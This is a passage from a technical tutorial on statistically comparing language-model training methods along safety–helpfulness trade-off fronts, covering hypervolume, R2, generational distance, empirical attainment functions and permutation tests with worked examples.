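The choice of units affects hypervolume rankings less than the choice of reference point. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that rescaling an objective changes every area by the same factor, so the order of the fronts stays the same. With the epsilon indicator, rescaling can change the order. Stretching an axis unevenly can change the hypervolume order too. For example, plotting the logarithm of the failure rate would make the difference between 90% and 98% safety look much larger, and could change the ranking of A and C.

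If two fronts swap ranks when the reference point changes, they are incomparable. C leads from (0, 0), so A is not better than C, and A leads from (50, 50), so C is not better than A. Since the fronts are not identical, they must be incomparable. Agreement between two reference points does not prove that one front is better. A leads C from both (20, 20) and (50, 50), even though the fronts cross.

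Researchers who have both fronts can compare them conclusively by measuring, for each front, the area of the goals that it attains and the other does not. With (0, 0) as the reference point, this area is 490 for A against C and 514 for C against A. Both are positive, so the fronts are incomparable. For A and B the two areas are 850 and 0, so A is better. Theorem 1 does not apply to this indicator because it is pairwise. The indicator can't distinguish "better" from "dominates" or "strictly dominates", but it does show whether two fronts cross, which the difference between their hypervolumes does not.

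### An average over users

Hypervolume and its variants were long the only unary indicators known to rise every time a front improves. Schäpermeier and Kerschke proved that an exact version of another indicator, R2, falls every time a front improves. R2 averages over users with different priorities. Each user gives safety a weight *w* and helpfulness a weight 1 − *w*, multiplies each score's shortfall from 100 by its weight, and picks the setting on the front where the larger of the two products is smallest. R2 is the average of this smallest value over all *w* from 0 to 1.

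For the example fronts, exact R2 is 11.8 for A, 12.8 for C and 15.2 for B. R2 ranks A ahead of C, whereas hypervolume with reference point (0, 0) ranks C ahead of A. Both indicators respect dominance, so their disagreement is another proof that A and C are incomparable.

R2 needs an ideal point instead of a worst acceptable point, which is convenient for percentages because (100, 100) is the obvious choice. However, the ranking of A and C still depends on the assumption that every value of *w* is equally common among users. Researchers usually approximate the average with a fixed list of weights, so a useful new setting may leave R2 unchanged if no weight on the list favours it. This approximation never gives the better of two fronts a worse value, but it can give both the same value.

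### Distance to an ideal front

Generational distance is the average distance from a front's points to the nearest points of the best possible front. An example from Zitzler and colleagues shows that it can rank a worse front ahead of a better one. With the axes reversed so that higher scores are better, the best possible settings in the example are (99, 100) and (100, 90). A model at (98, 95) is 5.1 away from the nearest of these, (99, 100), while a model at (97, 91) is 3.2 away from the nearest, (100, 90). Generational distance therefore ranks (97, 91) ahead of (98, 95), although (98, 95) is better on both scores.

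Inverted generational distance is the average distance from each point of a reference front to the nearest point of the front under test. It improves on generational distance by giving a worse value to a front that leaves part of the range uncovered. But it counts any difference from a reference point as an error, even when the model is better than the reference point. Suppose the reference front consists of (100, 50) and (50, 100). A model at (80, 80) has an inverted generational distance of 36.1. A model at (75, 75) is worse by 5 percentage points on both scores but gets a better value, 35.4.

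*Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (2023) traces the problem to this feature of the distance and shows that a modified indicator, IGD+, avoids it. IGD+ counts only how far a model falls short of a reference point on each score. In the same example, (80, 80) falls short of each reference point by 20 on one score and (75, 75) falls short by 25, so IGD+ ranks them correctly. Like R2 with a fixed list of weights, IGD+ can still give a better front the same value as a worse one. *Speeding up Local Search for the Indicator-based Subset Selection Problem* (2025) warns that the unmodified indicator can mislead, and recommends hypervolume as a reasonable first choice because it respects dominance.

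Both distances also need a reference front, and nobody knows the best possible trade-off between safety and helpfulness for language models. Researchers can pool the best points of the methods they are comparing, but the result depends on which methods they include. With the pooled points of A, B and C as the reference front, A has an inverted generational distance of 3.9 and C has 6.1, partly because three of the five reference points are A's own. If a fourth method adds the points (99, 57) and (97, 59), both close to C's safest setting, A's distance rises to 5.1 and C's falls to 4.8, so C is now ahead. *Dominance Move* (2017) warns that different reference sets can easily lead to inconsistent rankings.

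*How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) concludes that inverted generational distance may not be very practical, because it requires a reference front of densely and evenly spaced points. To measure closeness to the best front, it recommends GD+, a modified generational distance that respects dominance and can use the pooled points as its reference. But with that reference, every method whose settings are all among the best gets a perfect score of zero, so A and C would tie.

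### Diversity scores

Diversity scores measure how many points a front has, how far apart its ends are, or how evenly its points are spaced. The points of A and B have the same arrangement, so every diversity score is the same for both fronts. For example, the distance between the end points is 39 for both A and B, and 36 for C. A front made up of a system that refuses everything, at (100, 0), and a system that complies with everything, at (0, 100), would score higher than all three, at 141.

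In their work on set-based optimisation, Zitzler and colleagues give a simple check for whether an indicator respects dominance. Adding a point that the front already matches or beats must leave the indicator's value unchanged, and adding any other point must improve it. Most diversity scores fail the second condition, because adding a useful setting very close to an existing one can make the spacing less even and lower the score even though the front has improved.

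A diversity score therefore can't show that one front is better than another, or even no worse. It can show that a sweep left a large gap between two settings, or that a method offers only a narrow range of choices. Zitzler and colleagues suggest using it to break ties left by an indicator that respects dominance, so that it can never contradict the dominance relation.

### Why more training runs do not help

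Theorem 1 is about single fronts whose scores are known exactly, so its limitation remains even without noise, which makes comparisons harder. If each of two methods produced the same front in every run, their scores would have no uncertainty, but a finite set of unary indicators would still not always show whether one front was better.

Suppose that hypervolume from (0, 0) averages 7,200 for A's training method and 7,224 for C's, with a standard deviation of 30 between runs. With three runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is about 24, as large as the difference. With 300 runs of each, the standard error is about 2.4 and the p-value is tiny, so the researchers can be confident that C's method has the higher average from (0, 0). But if they measured the same runs from (50, 50), they might be just as confident that A's method has the higher average. Although neither result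 would be due to chance, they wouldn't show that one method's fronts are better than the other's.

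## The attainment function

Training with one method several times produces several fronts, so comparing two methods requires summarizing each method's fronts. Mean hypervolume is one such summary, but it depends on a reference point and can't show that one method's fronts are better than another's. The attainment function keeps more detail by giving, for each goal, the probability that a single run of the method attains it.

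### Why an average front misleads

Suppose a method has no adjustable setting. Half of its runs produce a cautious model at (95, 40), and the other half produce a permissive one at (55, 90). The mean result is (75, 65), but no run attains that goal, because the cautious models are not helpful enough and the permissive ones are not safe enough. A deployer with one model of each kind could reach (75, 65) on average by tossing a coin for each prompt, but training once produces only one of them.

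Grunert da Fonseca, Fonseca and Hall (2001) warn in *Inferential performance assessment of stochastic optimisers and the attainment function* that the mean can even lie beyond the best possible front. This can happen wherever that front bends towards low scores on both axes.

Averaging whole fronts also requires choosing which points to average together. Matching points by setting does not help if the same setting gives a cautious model in one run and a permissive model in the next. Matching them by rank fails when the fronts have different numbers of points. The Aumann mean, a standard average for random sets, avoids matching by averaging every point of one front with every point of the other. Two fronts of three points each then have an average of up to nine points. As Grunert da Fonseca and colleagues point out, some of these points may dominate others, and some may again be unattainable.

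A more careful method is to fix a safety target and average the best helpfulness that each run achieves at that target. This average never exceeds what the best run achieved. However, it is undefined at safety targets that some runs can't meet, and averaging safety at fixed helpfulness generally gives a different curve.

Researchers can also skip the averaging and draw every run's points on one chart. Fonseca and Fleming (1996), in *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers*, objected that such a chart shows how good individual points tend to be but mostly hides how each run's points are spread along the trade-off. *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of language-model architectures, rejects such charts for a similar reason. López-Ibáñez, Stützle and Paquete (2010) write in *Graphical Tools for the Analysis of Bi-objective Optimization Algorithms*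 that when the charts get crowded, researchers often print one "representative" run instead, which they may have chosen arbitrarily.

### Counting the runs that attain a goal

Fonseca and Fleming's solution was to count runs instead of averaging scores. Grunert da Fonseca and colleagues later turned the idea into a formal definition. Let X be the front that one run produces, which is random because training is random. For a goal *z* with safety target *s* and helpfulness target *h*, the attainment function is

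α(*z*) = P(some point of X has safety ≥ *s* and helpfulness ≥ *h*).

Nobody knows α exactly, but *n* independent runs give an estimate, the empirical attainment function (EAF):

α*ₙ*(*z*) = (number of runs whose front attains *z*) / *n*.

For a single front, the EAF is 1 at the goals that the front attains and 0 elsewhere. These values form the infinite list of scores to which Theorem 1 does not apply. With several runs, the EAF is the average of their lists. Unlike an average of fronts, this average always has a clear meaning, since a value of 0.6 at a goal means that 60% of the runs attained it.

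For any one goal, the EAF is the percentage of independent runs that attain it, so the usual formula for the standard error of a percentage applies. If three of five runs attain a goal, the estimate is 60% with a standard error of √(60 × 40/5), or about 22 percentage points. The sample size is the number of runs, not the number of settings, so the eleven operating points that Lee, Cho and Park got from a single model form one front and count as one run.

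When every run gives a single operating point, the attainment function is the joint cumulative distribution function of the harmful compliance rate and the over-refusal rate. Its value at the goal (90, 80), for example, is the probability that a run's one model has a harmful compliance rate of at most 10% and an over-refusal rate of at most 20%. The attainment function also covers runs that give several points, so a method with one fixed setting and a method with a sweep of settings can appear on the same chart. It does not correct for the number of settings, though, and a run with eleven settings has more chances to attain a goal than a run with one.

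### Five runs by hand

Suppose researchers train a hypothetical method, K, five times. The table lists each run's front and its best helpfulness at each of four safety targets.

| Run of K | Operating points | Safety 60 | Safety 70 | Safety 80 | Safety 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (90, 60), (70, 80) | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | (80, 70), (60, 90) | 90 | 70 | 70 | none |
| 3 | (90, 50), (70, 70) | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
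| 4 | (80, 75) | 75 | 75 | 75 | none |
| 5 | (90, 40), (60, 85) | 85 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The EAF at the goal (80, 60) is the fraction of runs whose entry in the column for safety 80 is at least 60. Runs 1, 2 and 4 qualify, so the EAF is 0.6. At (70, 70) it is 0.8, because only run 5 falls short, and at (90, 70) it is 0.

Sorting each column from high to low gives the EAF at every goal.

| Highest helpfulness attained by | Safety 60 | Safety 70 | Safety 80 | Safety 90 |
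|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 run | 90 | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| at least 2 runs | 85 | 75 | 70 | 50 |
| at least 3 runs | 80 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| at least 4 runs | 75 | 70 | 50 | none |
| all 5 runs | 70 | 40 | 40 | none |

A safety target between two columns uses the column to its right, since the runs have no settings in between. For example, the goal (65, 72) uses the column for safety 70, where two runs reach a helpfulness of 72, so its EAF is 0.4.

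### The 50% attainment surface

Each row of the second table describes an attainment surface, the boundary of the region of goals that at least a given share of the runs attain. With two scores, this boundary is a staircase-shaped line. The 50% attainment surface is the two-score counterpart of a median. For five runs, the row for at least three runs describes this surface, which has corners at (60, 80), (70, 70), (80, 60) and (90, 40).

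The outermost surface bounds the goals that at least one run attained, and the innermost bounds those that every run attained. Both are sensitive to the number of runs, because a new run can only move the outermost surface outward and the innermost inward. The 25% and 75% surfaces are steadier measures of variability. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (Watanabe, 2023) draws the 50% surface as a line and shades the band between the 25% and 75% surfaces.

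The 50% surface need not resemble the front of any single run. Two of the four corners of K's surface, (60, 80) and (80, 60), are not operating points of any run. At least three runs attain each corner, but the runs differ from corner to corner, and only run 1 attains all four. Anyone who trains K should therefore expect a run to attain the whole 50% surface less than half the time. Fonseca and Fleming named this as perhaps the main limitation of their results. Their probabilities apply to one goal at a time, and they did not know how to estimate a surface that a run would attain as a whole with a given probability.

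Sorting columns is enough for a small example. *On the Computation of the Empirical Attainment Function* (Fonseca, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2011) gives the general method. It proves that every corner of the surface for *t* runs combines the lowest safety and the lowest helpfulness among *t* points, each from a different run. K's corner (80, 60) comes from (90, 60), (80, 70) and (80, 75), in runs 1, 2 and 4. Listing every such combination and keeping the best would work, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of runs.

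Their algorithm avoids the list by sorting all the points once by safety and once by helpfulness. It starts with the highest helpfulness as its target and lowers the target until *t* runs meet it. For K and *t* = 3, this happens at 80, where runs 1, 2 and 5 qualify. Next, it raises the safety target as far as it can without losing one of the *t* runs. It stops at 60, the highest safety that runs 2 and 5 reach with helpfulness of at least 80, and records the corner (60, 80). It then looks only at points with safety above 60 and resumes lowering the helpfulness target, which gives the corner (70, 70), and so on.

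For *m* points from *n* runs, the computing time grows in proportion to *m* log *m* + *nm*, and the paper shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate. Five runs of an eleven-setting sweep have at most 55 points, so the computation is almost instant, and training the models takes far more computing time.

### Subtracting one method's function from another's

Now suppose that researchers also train a rival method, L, five times.

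| Run of L | Operating points |
|---|---|
| 1 | (90, 60), (60, 90) |
| 2 | (90, 70), (60, 80) |
| 3 | (90, 50), (60, 90) |
| 4 | (90, 60), (60, 85) |
| 5 | (80, 60), (60, 95) |

Subtracting L's EAF from K's at each goal shows where each method is ahead.

| Goal | EAF of K | EAF of L | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 85) | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| (70, 70) | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| (80, 60) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
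| (90, 50) | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

L does better at both ends of the trade-off, while K is much more likely to produce a balanced model. With five runs each, differences this large can arise by chance, so a claim about the methods needs a hypothesis test.

López-Ibáñez and colleagues plot such differences over the whole plane. They pool the runs of both methods, find every point where the pooled EAF changes value, and count how many runs of each method attain it. One chart shows the goals that the first method attains more often, and a second shows those that the other attains more often, with darker shading for larger differences. Both charts include the outermost and innermost surfaces of the pooled runs, because outside that band either every run attains the goal or none does, so the difference is zero.

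In López-Ibáñez and colleagues' example, with 25 runs of each of two search algorithms, one algorithm led at both ends of the front and the other led very slightly in the middle. Most of the individual fronts were incomparable. They concluded that the first algorithm was preferable. This is reasonable if users' goals are spread along the whole front, but a user whose goal lies in the middle has no reason to prefer that algorithm. The charts are useful because they let such a user look up their own goal.

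### Rescaling the scores

Whether a run attains a goal depends only on whether each score is at least as high as its target. If *f* is a strictly increasing function, a score *x* is at least as high as a target *t* exactly when *f*(*x*) is at least as high as *f*(*t*). Applying *f* to every safety score and every safety target therefore doesn't change which runs attain which goals. The same is true for helpfulness, with the same function or a different one.

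For example, researchers could replace the safety percentage with minus the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate, so that 90% becomes 1 and 99% becomes 2. The goal (80, 60) becomes (0.70, 60), and runs 1, 2 and 4 of K still attain it. The surfaces stretch along the safety axis, but the EAF value at each goal stays the same, and so does the difference between K and L. The largest difference over all goals is therefore also unchanged, so any test based on it gives the same result.

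Comparisons based on hypervolume or the size of epsilon values lack this property. The property matters most for reward-model scores, because nobody can say whether a rise from 1 to 2 is worth as much as a rise from 2 to 3.

The rescaling function has to be the same for every run of both methods, so it is not safe to rescale each run by its own lowest and highest reward. The result also covers only the two final scores, not the measures that go into them. *ShallowDefend*'s helpfulness score is an average of two measures, and rescaling one before averaging could change which of two models counts as more helpful.

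### Mean hypervolume is an average over goals

The attainment function also explains what a comparison of mean hypervolumes measures. Let *R* be the region of goals above the reference point, and let the indicator 1[X attains *z*] equal 1 if the front X attains *z* and 0 if it does not. The hypervolume of X is the area of the goals that it attains, or

HV(X) = ∫*ᵣ* 1[X attains *z*] d*z*.

Now take the expected value over runs. Because the indicator is never negative, we can take the expectation inside the integral. The expected value of something that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, which here is α(*z*). Therefore

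E[HV(X)] = ∫*ᵣ* α(*z*) d*z*.

*The Relationship Between the Covered Fraction, Completeness and Hypervolume Indicators* (Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca, 2011) proves a more general version, in which some goals can carry more weight than others. The equation also holds exactly for a finite number of runs, with the mean of the observed hypervolumes on the left and the EAF on the right. *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms* (López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof for curves that plot an algorithm's best result so far against computing time.

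K's data confirm it. Measured from (0, 0), the hypervolumes of the five runs are 6,800, 6,800, 5,900, 6,000 and 6,300, with a mean of 6,360. The areas under K's five attainment surfaces are 7,550, 7,050, 6,500, 5,700 and 5,000, also with a mean of 6,360. The means are equal because a goal with an EAF of 0.6, for example, lies inside three of the five fronts and three of the five surfaces. Dividing the mean by 10,000 gives 63.6%, the probability that a random run of K attains a goal drawn at random from all pairs of targets between 0 and 100.

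Since the integral adds up the whole region, a lead at some goals can cancel a deficit at others. L's mean hypervolume is 6,960, 600 higher than K's. The goals where L's EAF is higher add 720 to this difference, and those where K's is higher subtract 120. The mean hypervolumes don't show that K attains (70, 70) four times as often as L.

Gains and losses can cancel almost completely. Suppose one method produces front A and another produces front C in every run. Their attainment functions differ by 1, the largest possible amount, at every goal that only one of the fronts attains. Measured from (0, 0), these goals cover an area of 1,004, yet the mean hypervolumes differ by only 24. Giving more weight to the goals deployers care about makes the average more relevant to them, but gains and losses still cancel within the weighted region. If one method's attainment function is at least as high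 as the other's at every goal, nothing cancels, and its mean hypervolume is at least as high for every reference point and every choice of weights.

The identity also suggests a way to choose a single "mean" surface for a chart. The Vorob'ev expectation is the attainment surface whose area is closest to the mean hypervolume. For K this is the 50% surface, with an area of 6,500.

### Goals attained together

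Two methods can have the same attainment function but behave very differently. For example, one goal might be cautious, (90, 50), and another permissive, (60, 80). An all-or-nothing method produces a front with both points in half of its runs and only the poor model (60, 50) in the other half. An either-or method produces (90, 50) alone in half of its runs and (60, 80) alone in the other half.

| Probability that one run attains | All-or-nothing | Either-or |
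|---|---|---|
| the cautious goal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| the permissive goal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both goals | 0.5 | 0 |
| at least one of the two | 0.5 | 1 |

The attainment functions agree at these two goals and at all others, so a plot of their difference would be blank. Both methods always attain the goals that (60, 50) meets. They attain a goal half the time if (60, 50) doesn't meet it but (90, 50) or (60, 80) does, and they never attain any other goal. The mean hypervolume from (0, 0) is 4,650 for both.

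The choice between them still matters to a company that trains only once. If the company wants one adjustable model for both cautious and permissive customers, the all-or-nothing method succeeds half the time and the either-or method never does. If either goal would do, the either-or method always succeeds. The choice makes no difference only when the company has one particular goal.

The second-order attainment function captures it. For two goals *y* and *z*,

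α₂(*y*, *z*) = P(one run attains both *y* and *z*),

and the estimate from data is the share of runs that attained both. For the cautious and permissive goals, it is 0.5 for the all-or-nothing method and 0 for the either-or method. Setting *y* equal to *z* gives back the ordinary attainment function, so no information is lost.

The covariance function compares this probability with what it would be if attaining one goal had no bearing on attaining the other:

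cov(*y*, *z*) = α₂(*y*, *z*) − α(*y*) α(*z*).

The covariance is positive if runs tend to attain the two goals together and negative if they tend to attain one without the other. *Exploring the Performance of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimisers with the Second-Order Attainment Function* (Fonseca, Grunert da Fonseca and Paquete, 2005) shows that it always lies between −0.25 and 0.25. Of the two invented methods, all-or-nothing reaches the upper limit (0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25) and either-or reaches the lower limit (0 − 0.25 = −0.25).

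The covariance function also determines how much hypervolume varies between runs, because the variance of hypervolume is the integral of the covariance over all pairs of goals. The all-or-nothing method's hypervolume is either 6,300 or 3,000, while the either-or method's is either 4,500 or 4,800. Reporting standard deviations along with the means would show that the methods differ, but not how.

Suppose a deployer has a permissive goal, (60, 85), and a cautious goal, (90, 50). Runs 2 and 5 of method K attain the permissive goal and runs 1 and 3 attain the cautious one, so no run attains both. K's second-order EAF is therefore 0, and its covariance is 0 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.16. Four of method L's five runs attain each goal and three attain both, so its second-order EAF is 0.6 and its covariance is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.04. L's covariance is slightly negative even though most of its runs attain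 both goals. The covariance measures how attaining one goal relates to attaining the other, so a deployer who needs both should look at the second-order EAF, which is the share of runs that attain both.

The second-order function depends on two goals with two targets each, so a full plot would need four dimensions for the goals alone. Fonseca, Grunert da Fonseca and Paquete suggest fixing one goal and drawing the surfaces for the other. A deployer with a firm requirement could use it as the fixed goal and see which other goals the same run is likely to meet. Fonseca and colleagues also draw brackets between pairs of goals whose covariance passes a threshold. They did this for two versions of a genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds and selects candidate designs, running each version 21 times on a control engineering problem. One version had extra rules to keep the candidates spread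 out. In that version, pairs of goals with a covariance above 0.21 were generally close together and pairs below −0.21 were farther apart, so runs that did well in one part of the front tended to do badly in a distant part. The other version had no covariances as strongly negative.

The second-order attainment function gives the probability that a run attains both *y* and *z*, which is the probability that its front weakly dominates the front made up of those two points. More generally, the probability that a run weakly dominates a fixed front with *k* points is the probability that it attains all *k* points as goals, given by the attainment function of order *k*. For front B, which has three points, the order is three. In *The Attainment-Function Approach to Stochastic Multiobjective Optimiser Assessment and Comparison*, Fonseca and Grunert da Fonseca show that the probability that a run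 comes within a given epsilon value of a reference front is the same function evaluated at correspondingly easier goals.

If no front has more than *k* points, the attainment function of order *k* fully describes the random behaviour of the fronts. For a sweep of eleven settings, that means order eleven, which is far beyond what researchers can compute or estimate from a handful of runs. In 2011, Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca knew of no practical use of even the third-order function.

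### Software

The Python package moocore computes the EAF for two or three scores. Its function for differences, *eafdiff*, has an option for scores where higher is better. The basic function, *eaf*, does not, so users should negate every score before the calculation and negate the results afterwards. The older R package *eaf* is obsolete, and its developers, López-Ibáñez, Chiarandini and colleagues, direct users to moocore or to mooplot, which draws the charts. Watanabe's tool plots surfaces and bands for two scores and also accepts scores where higher is better. For second-order functions, *Attainment Function Tools* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and colleagues, 2011) provides a C program that tests for differences between two methods, assuming both have the same number of runs.

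## Testing whether two attainment functions differ

Method K attained the goal (70, 70) in four of its five runs and method L in one of five. But the two methods differ most at this goal, so anyone searching for a difference would have picked it. A fair test has to account for both the small samples and this search.

### The largest gap and its p-value

Fonseca and colleagues test the null hypothesis that two methods have the same attainment function,

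H₀: α*ₖ*(*z*) = α*ₗ*(*z*) for every goal *z*,

against the alternative that the functions differ for at least one goal. Their statistic is the largest gap between the two EAFs:

D = max over *z* of | EAF*ₖ*(*z*) − EAF*ₗ*(*z*) |.

This extends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of a single score by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. For K and L, D is 0.6.

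With a single score and no ties, chance produces a given gap equally often whatever the distribution of the scores, so one table of thresholds serves every experiment. With fronts, the frequency depends on how the fronts vary, so researchers have to work it out from their own runs by permutation:

1. Compute the two EAFs and record the largest gap.
2. Pool the fronts of both methods, keeping each front whole, and deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
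3. Compute the EAFs of the two groups and search all goals again for the largest gap.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every possible division of the runs, or for several thousand random ones.
5. Take as the p-value the fraction of divisions, including the real one, whose largest gap is at least as large as the real gap.

Step 3 corrects for searching over goals, because it also uses the goal with the largest gap for each shuffled division. The ten runs of K and L can be divided in 252 ways, and 130 of these give a largest gap of 0.6 or more, so the p-value is 130/252, or 0.52. If the researchers had chosen (70, 70) before training and tested only that goal, the p-value would have been 52/252, or 0.21.

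Including the real division in step 5 matters when the divisions are random. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that if *b* of *m* random divisions give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value should be (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1), not *b*/*m*. With 20 random divisions, *b*/*m* would give a p-value of 0.05 or less in 9.5% of experiments where the methods were identical. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1) is exact. The procedure does not need large samples or continuous scores, as *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) notes for the one-score version.

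Shuffling assumes that both methods' fronts come from the same distribution, which is a stronger condition than having equal attainment functions. The all-or-nothing and either-or methods have equal attainment functions but different distributions, so the false alarm rate when comparing them may not be exactly 5%. With equal numbers of runs, the difference from 5% shrinks as the number of runs grows. Runs normally share their test prompts, so shuffling whole runs supports conclusions only about those prompts.

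### Two experiments from 2005

Fonseca and colleagues applied the test to the two genetic algorithms whose covariances they had compared, with 21 runs of each. They also compared two local-search methods, which improve a solution by small changes, with 25 runs of each. The problem was to route a salesman through 100 cities, with two objectives to minimize. For both pairs of algorithms, they ran a second-order version of the test, which finds the largest gap between the second-order EAFs across all pairs of goals. They used 10,000 random permutations.

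| Comparison | Test | Largest gap | Gap to exceed at the 5% level | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithms | First-order | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.091 |
| Genetic algorithms | Second-order | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.016 |
| Local search | First-order | 0.680 | 0.560 | 0.004 |
| Local search | Second-order | 0.840 | 0.720 | 0.002 |

The local-search result is a useful check because one variant could try every change to a route that the other could, and others as well. The test detected a difference, and the variant with more options was more likely to attain the goals where the gap passed the threshold. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the functions differ somewhere, but it doesn't establish that one method is better.

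For the genetic algorithms, only the second-order test gave a significant result (p ≤ 0.05). The version with rules for keeping its candidates spread out was more likely to attain certain pairs of goals in the same run. Fonseca and colleagues expected the second-order test to be more likely to detect a real difference because it uses more of the data. The second-order gap is never smaller than the first-order gap, since a pair can consist of the same goal twice. But the second-order test's threshold is also higher, at 0.714 rather than 0.571 here, so it could miss a difference that shows up mainly at single goals.

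An earlier analysis of a very similar experiment shows how correcting for the search makes differences harder to detect. In 1996, Fonseca and Fleming compared two such genetic algorithms, also with 21 runs each, by testing many points along the pooled 50% attainment surface separately. At the 95% confidence level, the version with spreading rules did significantly better at the ends of the front and significantly worse in the middle. At 99%, the deficit in the middle was no longer significant. They warned that an overall significance level was hard to state because there were so many tests and neighbouring ones were likely to depend on each other. Grunert da Fonseca and colleagues point out that a single test on the largest gap avoids this problem, but in the 2005 experiment that test did not find a significant first-order difference.

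The second-order tests took 6.5 hours for the genetic algorithms and 40 days for local search, on one processor of the time. The local-search fronts had about 2,400 to 2,500 points on average, so a sweep of eleven settings would need far less computation. Guerreiro and colleagues' program for these tests gives a p-value only when the result is significant, so researchers who want to report p-values for nonsignificant results need to compute them separately.

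### What a few training seeds allow

With three runs of each method, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three, one for each method. Swapping the names of the two groups leaves the size of the gap unchanged, so at least two of the 20 divisions give a gap as large as the real one. The two-sided p-value therefore can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10, even if every run of one method is far better than every run of the other.

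| Runs per method | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value | Gap needed at the 5% level, one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 2/20 = 0.10 | impossible |
| 4 | 70 | 2/70 = 0.029 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 252 | 2/252 = 0.008 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 | 0.7 |
| 20 | about 1.4 × 10¹¹ | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.45 |

The last column is for a single score without ties. To derive it for *n* runs per method, we sort all 2*n* scores from best to worst and go through them in order, taking one step up for each score from the first method and one step down for each from the second. These steps form a walk that ends where it began. At each point, its height divided by *n* is the gap between the methods, so a gap of *k*/*n* means the walk reached height *k* or −*k*.

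To count the walks that reach *k*, reverse every step after the first arrival there. The walk then ends at 2*k* instead of 0. Every walk that ends at 2*k* arises in this way exactly once, and there are C(2*n*, *n* − *k*) of them, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If *k* is more than half of *n*, no walk has time to reach both *k* and −*k*, so

P(gap ≥ *k*/*n*) = 2 C(2*n*, *n* − *k*) / C(2*n*, *n*).

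For smaller *k*, the formula counts some walks twice, but the error is negligible for 20 runs and a gap of 0.45. With five runs, a gap of 0.8 has a p-value of 20/252, or 0.08, so only a gap of 1.0 is significant at the 0.05 level. With ten runs, a gap of 0.6 is slightly too small, with a p-value of 0.052. Real Statistics' *Two-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov Table* lists the thresholds for significance for many sample sizes, and *Efficient exact calculation of p-values of the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Kuiper tests*, by Dimitrova et al., covers scores with ties.

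A gap of 1.0 means that there is a goal that every run of one method attains and no run of the other attains. Real differences between methods will often produce a smaller gap. Suppose one method attains a goal with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. With five runs each, the chance of a gap of 1.0 at that goal is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The chance that the gap at that goal reaches the table's threshold is 41% with ten runs each and 91% with twenty.

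One way to make a test with few runs more sensitive is to train the cheaper method more times. Ten runs of a baseline and three of a new method can be divided into groups of ten and three in 286 ways, which is enough for a p-value below 0.01.

Another is a one-sided test, which uses the largest lead of one method named in advance. Fonseca and Grunert da Fonseca mention this possibility for attainment functions. Hodges, in *The Smirnov two-sample test*, considers the version for a single score often appropriate for testing whether a new treatment gives larger values than the standard one. With three runs of each method, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. But fronts can cross. If all the new method's runs attain a goal that none of the rival's do, and all the rival's runs attain another goal that none of the new method's do, swapping the methods' names gives an equally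 large lead, so the p-value is at least 0.10 again.

Pairing each run of one method with a run of the other that started from the same model and seed can make the comparison more sensitive, because paired runs share some of their random variation. However, the test may then swap method labels only within pairs. Five pairs allow 32 arrangements, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.06. At least six pairs are needed for a significant result at the 0.05 level.

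### Why two scores need a larger gap

The one-score thresholds are lower bounds on the thresholds for fronts. A goal with a helpfulness target of 0 constrains only safety, so a run attains it if its safest setting is safe enough. Searching only these goals is the same as running a one-score test on each run's highest safety score. The full search also covers goals that constrain only helpfulness and goals that constrain both, so in every division of the runs, its largest gap is at least as large as the one-score gap. Large gaps therefore occur by chance at least as often, and the threshold is at least as high.

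The argument works only if no two runs have the same score. If every sweep includes a setting that refuses everything, all the runs tie at a safety score of 100. The researchers can then choose any safety target at which the runs' best helpfulness scores all differ, and the same reasoning applies.

The ten runs of K and L show the effect on p-values.

| Largest gap | p-value, one score | p-value, pooled fronts of K and L |
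|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

In these data, only one division and its mirror image have a gap of 1.0, but other fronts could have several such pairs. With four runs per method, a second pair would raise the p-value from 2/70 to 4/70, or 0.057, so even complete separation at some goal would not be significant at the 0.05 level.

In Fonseca and colleagues' experiments with 21 runs per method, the threshold for a significant gap was 13/21 (0.62) for the genetic algorithms, compared with 9/21 (0.43) for a single score. With 25 runs, it was 0.60 for the local-search methods, compared with 0.40 for a single score. If two methods attain a goal with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the chance of seeing a gap of at least 13/21 at that goal with 21 runs each is only 53%. The larger thresholds depend on the fronts in each experiment, so they are a rough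 guide for language models, but they suggest that a test with even 20 training runs per method may miss large differences.

### Dominance ranking

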